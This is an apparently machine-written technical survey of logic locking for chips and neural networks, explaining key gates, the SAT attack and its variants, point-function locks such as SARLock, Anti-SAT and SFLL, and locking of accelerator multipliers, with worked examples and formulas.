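# Locking neural networks with a secret key: logic-locked chips, encrypted weights and the attacks on them

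## What a locked neural network is and what it should withstand

A locked neural network is a trained model that its owner has altered so that it answers accurately only with a secret key. Suppose a company installs a model on its customers' devices to sort photographs into ten equally common classes. Someone copies the model file from one device and runs it on an ordinary computer. If the lock works, the copy should be right about one time in ten, the same as random guessing (the chance accuracy). On the customer's device, which holds the key, the same file should classify as well as it did when the company finished training it.

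Companies put models on customers' devices despite the risk of copying because a local model answers faster than a distant server and keeps the customer's data on site. Pei, Liu and Liu (2026), in *LymphNode*, name health care and finance as industries that require this. A cloud service can limit how often a stranger queries its model, but the company loses that control once the stranger has the device. A thief who copies the model avoids the expense of collecting data, labelling it and training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, add that an attacker may also want the parameters in order to work out inputs that fool the model or to reconstruct sensitive examples from its training data.

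### What the key acts on

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The work happens in neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias:

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

The sum $z$ is the pre-activation value. The neuron then applies an activation function, most often ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 3 and 4, weights 2 and −1 and no bias, $z$ is 2, and the neuron outputs 2. If the sign of $z$ is reversed, the neuron outputs 0. One bit can control this reversal, and a well-known lock works this way on selected neurons. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the answers are right, so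 those numbers contain nearly everything the owner paid for.

An accelerator is a chip built to do all this multiplying and adding in parallel. Its core is usually a systolic array, a grid of small units that each multiply two numbers per clock tick, add the product to a running sum and pass data to a neighbour. Goldstein, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation*, point out that models for mobile devices have outgrown the memory on such chips. Their weights must be loaded from separate memory, over wires that a thief who opens the device can tap. Lock designers therefore tend to assume that the weights will leak, and rely on the key alone for protection.

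The key is a string of binary digits, called key bits, and each bit often controls one logic gate, neuron or switch. Depending on the lock, the key may alter the accelerator's circuit, the neurons, the stored weights, the input or the order of the values inside the model.

### Who holds what

The model owner trains the model, locks it and chooses the key. The licensed user has a device that contains the key but does not reveal it. The component that holds the secret is the root of trust. It can be, for example, a tamper-proof memory or a physical unclonable function (PUF), which is a circuit that derives a device-specific secret from small manufacturing variations.

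The pirate lacks the key but has almost everything else. *Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020) assumes a pirate who knows the network's structure and every locked weight, and who has a modest set of labelled examples resembling the training data. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a lock for language models, allows for a conspiracy of users, cloud providers and network operators. It also assumes that the pirate cannot run unauthorised models on the locked accelerator. Otherwise, a pirate could presumably load a small network with known weights and observe how the key affects it.

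A lock built into the chip must also withstand attacks by the factory that makes it. In *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography*, Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek (2026) describe the usual process. The design house locks the circuit and sends the layout to an outside foundry, but keeps the key. After the foundry returns the finished chips, the design house writes the key into each chip's tamper-proof memory. A dishonest foundry can use the layout to reconstruct the netlist, the full list of gates and the wires between them. It needs the key if it wants to make and sell extra chips, because the lock is already in the silicon. If it only wants to steal the design, it can remove the lock instead.

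A pirate can also be a licensed user. Anyone who buys a device legally has an oracle, meaning a correctly unlocked chip or model that the attacker can query but not open. In an oracle-guided attack, the attacker feeds inputs to the oracle and uses its answers to find the key. In an oracle-less attack, the attacker has only the netlist or the weight file, and perhaps some labelled data. Li and colleagues tried both kinds on their language-model lock, and the oracle-guided attacks did better under otherwise equal settings. A lock that holds only against attackers without an oracle may still stop a foundry before the product goes on sale, but it offers much less protection afterwards.

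Some schemes assume a far weaker attacker. In *LymphNode*, the company operating the device keeps the weights sealed, and the attacker can only send queries and read the outputs. Good results against that attacker are weak evidence of security against one who has the weight file.

### Watermarks, licence checks and encrypted files

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's weights or behaviour that lets the owner prove authorship later, but it does not stop a thief from using the model. For this reason, *Authority Backdoor* (2025), which considers an insider who copies a deployed model, classes watermarks as purely reactive. They help in court only if the owner discovers the theft, which may never happen if the thief uses the copy privately.

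Ordinary software compares the product key a user types with the one it expects, and opens if they match. Alam and colleagues object that attackers have well-known ways to bypass this comparison, and that doing so gives them the complete product. A locked neural network uses the key in its arithmetic, so a wrong key gives wrong numbers and there is no comparison to bypass.

File encryption protects a model in storage and in transit, but a processor cannot run the encrypted file. Someone has to decrypt it first, which leaves the plain weights in memory for anyone who can read it. Alam and colleagues therefore make their lock require the key at every query. This reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it, since any scheme that decrypts weights must hold them in plain form somewhere while it computes. Sealed processor areas can hide the weights during that time, but they require extra hardware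 and slow the computation. Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted numbers, would remove the exposure altogether, but Li and colleagues judge that it requires so much computation that it is barely practical.

### The tests a lock must pass

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) requires at minimum that a locked model be unusable without the key and regain its original function with it. Restoring the function is the easier requirement to meet, because any reversible change to the weights can be undone exactly.

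How unusable a locked model is without the right key is usually measured by wrong-key accuracy, which is the model's accuracy under an incorrect key, averaged over random keys. Alam and colleagues tried 100 wrong keys on each of three image classifiers, and on average the locked models did no better than guessing. But a low average can hide individual keys that work well, and a pirate needs only one. When Li and colleagues disabled one component of their language-model lock and tried 100 random keys, some of the keys left the model working fairly well. Those keys happened to leave most of the important neurons in their original places.

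Goldstein and colleagues disagree that chance accuracy is always the right target, because a thief who sees a model guessing at random can tell that it is locked. They offer owners a "stealth" mode, in which the locked model loses only a little accuracy and its mix of answers looks normal. This seems a poor choice for a company that wants a stolen copy to be worthless, because a slightly less accurate classifier is still useful.

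The lock must also withstand a search for the key. Trying every key is impractical beyond a few dozen bits, so an attacker needs a cleverer search. The best known is the SAT attack, an oracle-guided attack on locked circuits. It rules out wrong keys using a Boolean satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that meet a set of conditions.

A pirate may also remove the lock instead of looking for the key. One earlier scheme ran a circuit's key through AES, a standard cipher that nobody knows how to break, and used the cipher's output to control the locked gates. To attack it, Aksoy and colleagues find where signals that depend only on the key meet the rest of the design, and cut the cipher away there. The severed wires become an ordinary key, which the SAT attack then finds without having to break AES. The counterpart for neural networks is the fine-tuning attack,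 which retrains the locked model on a small dataset until it works again without the key.

The lock must also add little overhead. Chip designers invented their own light locks because a real cipher takes up too much of a chip's area and time, as Pramod Subramanyan explains in the post *HOST 2015 Paper and Code Online*. On one large test circuit, designs with two earlier cipher-based locks took up to 11.6 and 59.8 times the area of the design by Aksoy and colleagues, which used a lightweight cipher. Locks inside a model can add far less, and Li and colleagues report under 0.1% extra computation for 7,168 key bits.

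### Accuracy, fidelity and the length of the key

Researchers score an attack by its accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the attacked model gets right. Fidelity is the share of the key that the attack recovers exactly or, where the lock shuffles neurons, the share of neurons it puts back in place. The two scores can differ widely, as Li and colleagues showed in 2024 with experiments on sign-flipping locks. On a small network for handwritten digits with a 64-bit key, a simple learning attack recovered all but four bits (93.8%), yet accuracy was 78.6%, against 98.1% for the original. On ResNet, a deeper image network, with a 196-bit key, the same attack recovered 56.6% of the bits, little better than the 50% expected from random guessing, yet accuracy was 95.1%, against 95.2% for the original.

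The ResNet result is a complete success for a pirate who wants to sell a working classifier. Fidelity matters more to an attacker who wants to use the copy to craft inputs that also fool the original.

The attack on ResNet had little protection to overcome. Li and colleagues also ran the locked network with 16 random wrong keys, and its average accuracy was 94.9%. A 196-bit key has about $10^{59}$ possible values, but nearly any of them will work. Goldstein and colleagues found the same problem with a lock that rearranges weights. Swapping single rows or columns under keys of up to 64 bits reduced accuracy by at most 2%, while swapping whole filters (the small grids of weights that an image network slides across a picture) under a 32-bit key reduced ResNet50's accuracy by 61.64%. The protection therefore depends more on what the key bits control than on how many there are. Large language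 models are even harder to disrupt, and in the *LLA* experiments sign-flipping degraded them only slightly in most configurations.

Some keys are also functionally identical. Thornton (2026), in *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, counts the keys that remain possible after each query to an oracle. In one test, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers had a 24-bit lock with randomly placed key gates. The count fell to 8,192 and stayed there, because the circuit behaves the same way under all of those keys. Since 8,192 is $2^{13}$, thirteen of the 24 bits add no protection, and a random guess unlocks the adder one time in 2,048. Thornton also reports that the surviving uncertainty fell below the advertised key length in all 70 published benchmark instances counted, but this is weaker evidence because any informative query removes some keys. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026)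 concludes that circuit designers should report how long the SAT attack takes and how many queries it needs, instead of key length alone.

### From locked circuits to locked language models

Jarrod Roy, Farinaz Koushanfar and Igor Markov introduced circuit locking in 2008 to stop foundries from overproducing chips. In 2015, Subramanyan, Ray and Malik presented the SAT attack in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* and used it to unlock many of the locked circuits they tried. Work on neural networks began a few years later. *Preventing Neural Network Model Exfiltration in Machine Learning Hardware Accelerators* (Isakov, Bu and colleagues, 2018) examined how thieves could take models from hardware devices and proposed obfuscation as a lower-overhead alternative to encryption. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal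 and Srivastava, 2020) introduced HPNN, a sign-flipping lock that requires training the network around a secret key. Deep-Lock, from the same year, encrypts the weights of networks that are already trained. Further schemes appeared up to 2022. In 2024, Li and colleagues recovered every key bit of HPNN in all the networks they attacked, including ResNet. Work then moved to language models. *LLA* and *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* both date from December 2025, and K-OTG gives a dummy response to any query without the key. In June 2026, *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* proposed publishing a model's weights while reserving some of its abilities for users with a key.

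## Locking a circuit with key gates, and the SAT attack that opens it

A modern chip factory costs so much that many companies design chips without owning one. Qualcomm and Broadcom, for example, send their layouts to foundries such as TSMC and Samsung. *Keynote* (Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of these "fabless" companies at about 1,350. A foundry can make extra chips and sell them itself, and Liu, Zuzak and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact*, consider this "overbuilding" the most worrying threat from outsourced manufacturing.

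Older defences stop fewer kinds of attacker. Camouflaging makes different gates look alike under a microscope. This can confuse a buyer who takes the chip apart, but not the foundry, which has to know what each gate is to make it. Split manufacturing divides the layout between two foundries, but it doesn't stop a buyer who holds the finished chip. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, locking protects against everyone in the supply chain as long as the key stays secret. By 2019 the idea had spread beyond universities. The chip-design software company Mentor Graphics had launched a framework that supports locking, and the US defence research agency DARPA had started a programme on locks against untrusted foundries.

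### One key gate

Roy, Koushanfar and Markov called their lock *EPIC* (2008), short for "ending piracy of integrated circuits". It adds XOR and XNOR gates to the wires of a finished design. The designer connects one input of each new gate to a wire and the other to a key bit. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so it passes the wire's signal unchanged if the key bit is 0 and inverts it if the key bit is 1. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its inputs are equal, so it does the opposite.

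Tan, Potluri and Aysu (2020), in *Efficacy of Satisfiability-Based Attacks in the Presence of Circuit Reverse-Engineering Errors*, lock a circuit that consists of a single NAND gate. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. The locked version has an AND gate in its place, which gives exactly the opposite outputs, followed by an XOR gate with key bit $k$:

$$c = (a \land b) \oplus k$$

Suppose both inputs are 1, so the AND gate outputs 1. If $k$ is 1, the XOR gate turns this into 0, as the original circuit would. If $k$ is 0, the 1 passes through and the output is wrong. In this circuit, the wrong key bit makes the output wrong for all four possible inputs. In a large circuit, a wrong key bit inverts the signal on one internal wire, and whether the error reaches an output depends on the other signals.

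Exchanging NAND for AND helps hide the key. If designers only inserted gates into an otherwise unchanged circuit, every XOR gate would need a 0 and every XNOR gate a 1, so a thief could read the key from the gate types. Moving an inversion from the circuit into the key gate breaks that link, though not always completely. Chakraborty and colleagues describe SAIL, an attack that trains a neural network on how design software rearranges the logic around an inserted gate, then reverses those changes. SAIL needs no working chip. It recovered up to 94% of the key bits where the changes stayed within one level of logic, but only about 49%, no better than guessing, where they spread over three levels.

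The foundry prints every chip from the same layout, so all of them need the same key. A customer who learned this key could pass it to the foundry, which could then unlock its extra chips. EPIC addresses this with public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. When a chip first powers up, it generates a pair of keys from a random number. The foundry sends the chip's public key to the designer, who uses it to encrypt the common key, signs the result and sends it back. Only that chip can decrypt the message. The designer must therefore take part in every activation, and the foundry never sees the common key.

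Later designers mostly argued about where to put the gates. Some chose wires where a wrong key bit would disturb many outputs. In 2012 JV Rajendran, Ramesh Karri and colleagues attacked locked circuits with software that chip makers use to generate test inputs, and proposed a gate placement that resisted the attack. According to *HOST 2015 Paper and Code Online*, this was the state of the art when the SAT attack appeared.

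### How the SAT attack works

The attacker has the locked netlist and a working chip as the oracle. They use a SAT solver to choose inputs for which the chip's output is certain to rule out at least one wrong key.

Write $C(X, K, Y)$ for the statement that the locked circuit, given input $X$ and key $K$, outputs $Y$. The attacker makes two copies of the circuit, gives them the same input but lets their keys differ, and asks the solver to satisfy

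$$C(X, K_1, Y_1) \land C(X, K_2, Y_2) \land (Y_1 \neq Y_2)$$

The attack then runs as follows.

1. The solver finds an input on which two candidate keys produce different outputs, called a distinguishing input. At least one of the two keys must be wrong.
2. The attacker applies that input to the working chip and notes the correct output.
3. The attacker adds a condition to the formula: both keys must reproduce this output on this input. Every key that answers wrongly drops out.
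4. The solver looks for another distinguishing input under the enlarged formula, and the attacker repeats the steps until none exists. The solver then returns any key that meets all the conditions.

The growing formula describes the surviving keys implicitly, so the attacker never has to list them. This lets the method handle keys with far too many possible values to enumerate.

Liu and colleagues give a short proof that the returned key works. Suppose the key produced a wrong output on some input. The true key produces the right output, so the two keys would disagree on that input. Both keys also meet every condition collected so far, so the solver would have found that input in step 4 instead of reporting that none was left. The returned key may therefore differ from the designer's, but it makes the circuit behave exactly as the designer's key does on every input. Tan and colleagues point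 out that the attacker therefore doesn't need to check the key on all possible inputs, which would be infeasible for a large circuit.

Subramanyan and colleagues ran the attack on 441 circuits locked according to six published proposals. It opened 418 of them (95%), and all six proposals were vulnerable. The attack opened some circuits even when the lock added 50% to their area. *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* (2015), from another group, reported a similar attack that worked out camouflaged circuits within minutes, although earlier work had suggested that the time would grow exponentially with the number of camouflaged gates.

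### A lock small enough to open by hand

Liu and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a circuit that has two input bits and a two-bit key. The correct key is 11. The original circuit outputs 1 for the input 01 and 0 for every other input.

| Input | Correct output | Key 00 | Key 01 | Key 10 | Key 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
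| 10 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) | 0 |

Keys 00 and 01 each fail on half the inputs, and key 10 fails on all of them. On average, the three wrong keys fail on two thirds of the inputs.

Suppose the solver first picks the input 00, for which keys 00 and 01 give different outputs. The working chip outputs 0, which rules out keys 00 and 10 because they would output 1. Keys 01 and 11 remain, and they give different outputs for the input 01. The chip outputs 1 for that input, which rules out key 01 and leaves only key 11. Breaking this lock takes two queries, whatever input the solver starts with.

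A slightly larger example from Chakraborty and colleagues shows why long keys gave so little protection. Their circuit has three input bits and eight possible keys. The first query removes four wrong keys, the second removes two and the third removes the last one. If every query halves the number of remaining keys, a 128-bit key needs only 128 queries. Real locks don't follow this pattern exactly, but the early ones came close enough that a few well-chosen queries usually broke them.

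### What the attacker has to have

The guarantee holds only if the attacker's netlist is accurate. A buyer has to dissolve the package, photograph the chip layer by layer and use software to identify the gates, which leads to mistakes. Tan and colleagues deliberately introduced such mistakes in 20 benchmark circuits and a RISC-V processor. When they misread a single NAND gate as a NOR gate, the attack succeeded in at most 7% of cases on any circuit, and never on most of them. When they misread an XOR gate as an XNOR gate, it succeeded every time on 18 of the 21 circuits, because the solver could cancel the mistake by flipping a key bit. The success rate fell exponentially as the number of random mistakes grew. Adding more key gates generally helped the attacker, presumably because more key bits can cancel more mistakes. These results offer some reassurance about attacks by buyers, but not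 about attacks by a foundry, which can work from the layout.

The attacker also has to control the circuit's inputs and see its outputs. This is hard because most chips contain registers that carry values from one clock tick to the next. Manufacturers build in a test path, the scan chain, for reading and writing these registers. An attacker with access to it can treat the logic between the registers as a circuit without memory. Kasarabada, Chen and Vemuri, in *On SAT-Based Attacks On Encrypted Sequential Logic Circuits*, note that defenders of circuits with registers usually assume the SAT attack depends on this access. Designers can scramble the scan chain with its own key or disable it before sale.

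The solver, finally, works with true-or-false variables, so the attack does not carry over directly to a neural network described in real numbers.

### Locks that fail on almost no input

A designer can slow the SAT attack by making each call to the solver harder or by forcing the attacker to make more calls. When Shen and Zhou surveyed the field in *Double DIP* in 2017, they saw no solid proposal for making the calls harder. The satisfiability problem is hard in the worst case, but nobody has a general method for producing hard instances. Most designers therefore tried to increase the number of calls.

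To resist the SAT attack, a lock must let each query rule out as few keys as possible. Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues proposed such a lock in *SARLock*. In its simplest form, the circuit compares the input with the key and flips the output when they match, except under the correct key. Each wrong key therefore fails only on the input that matches it, so each query rules out at most one key. With a two-bit key whose correct value is 11, key 00 fails only on input 00, key 01 only on 01 and key 10 only on 10. The attack needs three queries to rule out these three keys, and $2^n - 1$ queries for an $n$-bit key. For a 64-bit key, that is about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ queries, or nearly 600 years at a billion queries per second.

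Anti-SAT, which Xie and Srivastava (2016), in *Mitigating SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, introduced, reaches a similar result with two small blocks. One block computes a function $g$ that outputs 1 for a single input value $X_g$ and 0 for all others. The other computes the opposite function $\bar{g}$. Each block receives the circuit's input combined by XOR with its own half of the key, and an AND gate joins their outputs:

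$$Y = g(X \oplus K_1) \land \bar{g}(X \oplus K_2)$$

Whenever $Y$ is 1, it introduces an error into the circuit. If the two halves of the key are equal, both blocks receive the same value, so one of them must output 0 and no error occurs. If the halves differ, an error occurs only on the input $X = K_1 \oplus X_g$. The SAT attack has to work through all $2^n$ inputs because each one rules out a different group of wrong keys. But the key has $2n$ bits, and $2^n$ of its values are correct, so a 128-bit Anti-SAT key offers only 64 bits of resistance, even against guessing.

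Locks of this type are called point-function locks, after functions like $g$ that single out one point among all possible inputs. A chip with the wrong 64-bit SARLock key gives only one wrong answer in $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, so a pirate could sell it as it is. Shen and Zhou observe that the pirate can also repair the chip by picking any wrong key and adding a small circuit that flips the output back whenever the input equals that key.

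For this reason, SARLock's designers meant it to be added to an ordinary lock. The ordinary lock, with key $K_1$, causes many errors, while SARLock, with key $K_2$, is intended to keep the SAT attack from finishing. The design mixes the two keys, for example by XOR, so that an attacker cannot easily tell them apart.

### Nearly correct keys and missing blocks

Attackers responded with AppSAT and Double DIP, variants of the SAT attack that stop once they find an approximate key, one that makes the circuit behave correctly on most or nearly all inputs.

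Double DIP requires each distinguishing input to remove at least two wrong keys. The SARLock part of a combined lock cannot supply such inputs, because each input exposes only one of its wrong keys. The ordinary part can, so the attack's queries target that part. Once no qualifying input is left, the ordinary key is correct and the circuit fails on at most a few inputs. When several ordinary keys are correct, however, two wrong keys can share one SARLock error, and the attack may need about as many queries as the original SAT attack. Shen and Zhou show that it still succeeds if the attacker can separate the two parts of the key. A later attack by Shen, Rezaei and Zhou, in *SAT‐based Bit‐flipping Attack on Logic Encryptions*, first flips key bits to sort them into the two parts, then attacks each part.

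A pirate can also remove the lock. In Anti-SAT the added block outputs a constant 0 under the correct key, so someone who finds its output wire can disconnect it, tie it to 0 and obtain the original circuit without any key. The property that defeats the SAT attack also makes this wire easy to find. For random inputs $g$ is almost always 0 and $\bar{g}$ almost always 1, and an AND gate with two such skewed inputs stands out in a netlist. In *Security Analysis of Anti-SAT*, published in the same year as Anti-SAT, Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues (2016) estimated how often each wire carries a 1 and used the skew to locate the block. They succeeded on every variant of Anti-SAT within two minutes, including in circuits of up to 22,000 gates.

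### Stripping part of the function

If a lock leaves the original circuit intact underneath, an attacker can recover that circuit by removing the lock. *Provably-Secure Logic Locking*, by Yasin, Sengupta and colleagues, presents stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL), which alters the circuit before it goes to the foundry so that it gives wrong outputs for input patterns the designer selects. A restore unit compares each input with the key and flips the output back when they match. An attacker who removes the restore unit is left with a circuit that still fails on the selected patterns.

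In the more flexible version, SFLL-flex, the designer protects $c$ patterns, each of which fixes the values of $k$ input bits and leaves the others free. Liu and colleagues quote two results for it. A wrong key gives wrong outputs on a share of inputs equal to

$$c \cdot 2^{-k}$$

and the probability that the SAT attack finds the correct key within $q$ queries is

$$q \cdot 2^{\lceil \log_2 c \rceil - k}$$

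where the brackets round $\log_2 c$ up to a whole number. The case of a single protected pattern explains the second formula. Every wrong key fails on that pattern, so one query on it removes them all. The attack has to stumble on the pattern, and with $q$ tries at random its chance is $q$ in $2^k$.

If $c$ is a power of two, the success probability is $q$ times the error rate. With one pattern of 64 bits, a billion queries have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of succeeding, but a wrong key almost never has a noticeable effect. If the designer wants a wrong key to fail on one input in 1,024, then by this formula the attacker is certain to succeed by the 1,024th query, whatever $c$ and $k$ are. Liu and colleagues found no satisfactory compromise when they ran neural networks and other programs on a processor locked in this way.

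The proof mentioned in the SFLL paper's title covers particular attacks, and others soon followed. A changed pattern can leave traces in the gates around it. *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking* (2018) introduced attacks that examine both the structure of the netlist and the functions its parts compute. They defeated 65 of 80 SFLL-locked circuits, and 90% of the successful attempts needed no working chip. A foundry could therefore mount the attack before the first genuine product went on sale. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Implementing SFLL With No Structural Traces* reports that an earlier SFLL chip had left traces from which an attacker could infer the key. That chip's successor strips the function by actually removing logic.

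Even that may not hide the patterns. Liu and colleagues describe an attack by Joseph Sweeney, Marijn Heule and Lawrence Pileggi based on sensitivity, meaning how likely the output is to change when one input bit flips. In circuits with many inputs, neighbouring inputs tend to give the same output. A pattern whose output the designer has inverted then gives a different output from most of its neighbours, so a solver can search for it as an outlier. This exposed the protected patterns in many benchmark circuits. The three researchers suggest protecting only patterns whose sensitivity will look average after the inversion. That removes the clue, but the patterns left to choose from may not be the ones whose corruption would hurt a pirate most.

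### Error rates and the number of queries

Each lock so far has had to choose between causing many errors and surviving many queries. Liu and colleagues present this as a law for all logic locks. They define the error rate of a wrong key as the share of inputs on which it gives a wrong output, and the error rate of an input as the share of wrong keys that fail on it. The average of the first over all wrong keys equals the average of the second over all inputs, because both count the same wrong entries in the same table. In the two-bit example, 8 of the 12 entries for wrong keys are wrong, so both averages are two thirds. Call this number $\gamma$, and let $\lambda$ be the number of queries the SAT attack needs. The theorem is

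$$E[\lambda] \geq \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

where $E$ denotes the expected value. The proof takes one step. If there are $W$ wrong keys, a query on an average input removes at most $\gamma W$ of them, so removing all $W$ takes at least $1/\gamma$ queries on average. For the two-bit example the floor is 1.5, and the attack took two.

The theorem relies on an average over all inputs, but the solver chooses inputs on which the surviving keys disagree. If every wrong key fails on the same single input and nowhere else, then with $n$ input bits $\gamma$ is $2^{-n}$ and the theorem gives a lower bound of $2^n$ queries. The attack needs only one, because the keys disagree only on that input and the chip's answer to it rules out every wrong key. The theorem does hold for an attacker who draws inputs uniformly at random. A key that fails on a share $e$ of the inputs then survives for $1/e$ queries on average.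 Against a real solver, though, a low error rate is not enough. SARLock and Anti-SAT withstand it because they also spread their errors thinly over the inputs.

The theorem gives only a minimum number of queries, so a lock with many errors can still take many queries to break. For example, suppose SARLock is added to an ordinary lock. If a wrong ordinary key corrupts the output on half the inputs, $\gamma$ is close to one half and the minimum is about two queries. The SAT attack still needs at least $2^n - 1$, because the wrong keys whose ordinary part is correct each fail on a different input and must be eliminated one at a time.

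Double DIP opens such a lock anyway, so the number of queries needed for a perfect key is perhaps the wrong thing to count. A standard counting argument gives the number needed for a usable one. A key that fails on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs survives $m$ random queries with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is below $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are $2^k$ keys of $k$ bits, so the probability that any such bad key survives is below

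$$2^k e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

For a 128-bit key and $\varepsilon$ of 1%, about 9,400 queries bring this below 1%. Any key that fits all the answers is then almost certainly right on at least 99% of inputs. The attacker can draw the queries from ordinary use, and the 99% then applies to the inputs customers actually supply. Liu and colleagues' Strong Anti-SAT lock concentrates its errors on inputs that matter to the application, which makes a wrong key more harmful but also easier to detect with such queries.

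The argument doesn't establish how long it takes to compute a key that fits the answers. Liu and colleagues compare locks by the number of queries, assuming that each round of the attack takes the same time, but a solver may finish one round in milliseconds and never finish the next. A lock that runs its key through AES is the extreme case. A few thousand answers contain enough information to determine a usable setting of the key, but extracting the key from them would mean breaking the cipher. Such a lock can safely cause as many errors as its designer likes, as long as nobody removes the cipher from the circuit.

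## Locking the arithmetic of an accelerator

An accelerator spends nearly all its time multiplying and adding, so its multipliers are an obvious place for a lock. Unfortunately, neural networks tolerate wrong multiplications rather well. A neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of products, so one wrong product usually has little effect on the sum. A classifier's answer also depends only on which final score is highest, so small errors in the scores often don't change it.

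Point-function locks therefore do very little damage here. Suppose a wrong key makes a multiplier fail on one input in $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion). If the inputs were spread evenly and the network did a billion multiplications per picture, it would compute about one wrong product every four pictures, which would almost never change an answer.

If the errors do matter, a pirate can adapt the network to the faulty chip. Xie (2018), in *Circuit Design Obfuscation for Hardware Security*, describes an attacker who finds an approximate key, records the errors it causes, and works around them by tuning the network's weights or shifting the numbers that enter the adders. Xie's countermeasure raises the lock's error rate and uses a multiplier design that slows each round of the SAT attack.

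### How much error a network hides

Liu (2020), in *Emerging Opportunities and Challenges in Hardware Security*, measured this tolerance with SFLL, the lock that lets a designer choose how many inputs a wrong key affects. Liu locked the multiplier of a 32-bit 80386 processor, its largest block of logic without memory, using a range of SFLL settings. For each setting, Liu ran AppSAT to get an approximate key, listed the errors the multiplier made under that key, and injected them into a simulated processor running real programs. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues published the same experiment in 2021.

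Five of the programs classified images: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR10), photographs in a thousand classes (ILSVRC-2012) and flowers (Oxford102). The other nine came from PARSEC, a standard collection of general-purpose programs.

Settings that withstood more rounds of the SAT attack reduced accuracy less. To get a visible loss of accuracy on the most tolerant benchmarks, Liu had to use settings that the attack breaks in roughly 1,000 rounds, which takes minutes. By SFLL's formulas, a wrong key for such a lock produces errors on roughly one input in a thousand. A wrong key for a 32-bit point-function lock produces errors about four million times less often, so it won't disturb these networks unless the errors fall on inputs that they use constantly.

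The 80386 is a general-purpose processor from 1985, whereas an accelerator has hundreds or thousands of multipliers working at once. The additional multipliers probably don't make the lock more effective. If all the multipliers share one lock and one key, the proportion of wrong products stays the same, and if the designer locks only some of them, the proportion falls.

### Strong Anti-SAT

The lower bound on the number of queries depends on the error rate averaged over all inputs, so the designer can choose which inputs produce errors. Real programs use some inputs far more than others. *Strong Anti-SAT*, by Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, therefore concentrates the errors on a few "critical" inputs that matter to the application. Xie, one of the designers, had already used the name for a different construction in the 2018 dissertation.

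The new lock builds on Anti-SAT, whose two blocks compute opposite functions $g$ and $\bar{g}$, each with its own half of the key. It adds a function $H$ that can change the input before it reaches the blocks:

$$X' = H(X, K_1), \qquad Y = g(X' \oplus K_1) \land \bar{g}(X' \oplus K_2)$$

As before, the circuit makes an error whenever $Y$ is 1. For ordinary inputs, $H$ changes nothing and the lock works like Anti-SAT, so each input exposes only the wrong keys with one particular $K_1$. For a critical input, $H$ adjusts the value so that $g$ outputs 1 for a group of $K_1$ values. The designer picks $m$ critical inputs, where $m$ is a power of two, and $H$ divides the $2^n$ possible values of $K_1$ equally among them. Every wrong key then fails on exactly one critical input and at most one ordinary input.

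Here is one way to do this with three input bits, if $g$ outputs 1 only for 000 and the critical inputs are 000 and 100.

| First half of a wrong key | Critical input it fails on | Ordinary input it fails on |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | none |
| 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 100 | 100 | none |
| 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 110 | 100 | 110 |
| 111 | 100 | 111 |

A query on 101 rules out one row of the table. A query on 100 rules out the bottom four rows, after which 101, 110 and 111 can no longer separate any surviving keys. The SAT attack can't finish without querying both critical inputs, because the wrong keys that start with 000 or 100 fail nowhere else. An ordinary input adds to the count only if the solver picks it before the critical input of its group. If the solver picks at random, the chance of that is one half. There are $2^n - m$ ordinary inputs, so the expected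 number of queries is

$$\frac{2^n - m}{2} + m = \frac{2^n + m}{2}$$

This gives five queries for the example, and about 2.1 billion for a lock on 32 input bits with four critical inputs.

With a single block, a wrong key spoils only one critical input, however many the designer chose. To spoil more, the designer can use $l$ blocks, each with its own key and its own share of the critical inputs. A random wrong key then spoils about $l$ of the $m$ critical inputs. An ordinary input now drops out only after the solver has picked all $l$ of the critical inputs that cover it, so it has a chance of $l/(l+1)$ of adding to the count. The expected number of queries becomes

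$$\frac{l \cdot 2^n + m}{l + 1}$$

Each block needs $2n$ more key bits.

Liu tested these formulas on multipliers with 14 locked input bits and up to four critical inputs, and the observed number of queries was close to the prediction. With 16 input bits, raising the number of critical inputs from 4 to 32 made SFLL easier to break and Strong Anti-SAT slightly harder. For a single Strong Anti-SAT block, the formula's prediction rises only from 32,770 queries to 32,784.

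Strong Anti-SAT, like Anti-SAT, is vulnerable to a pirate removing the added block. Robust Strong Anti-SAT guards against this with an idea from SFLL. The designer changes the original circuit to invert its signal for every critical input, and changes the added block to invert it back. The two inversions cancel, so under every key the chip behaves exactly as it would with Strong Anti-SAT. If a pirate removes the block, the remaining multiplier fails on all the critical inputs.

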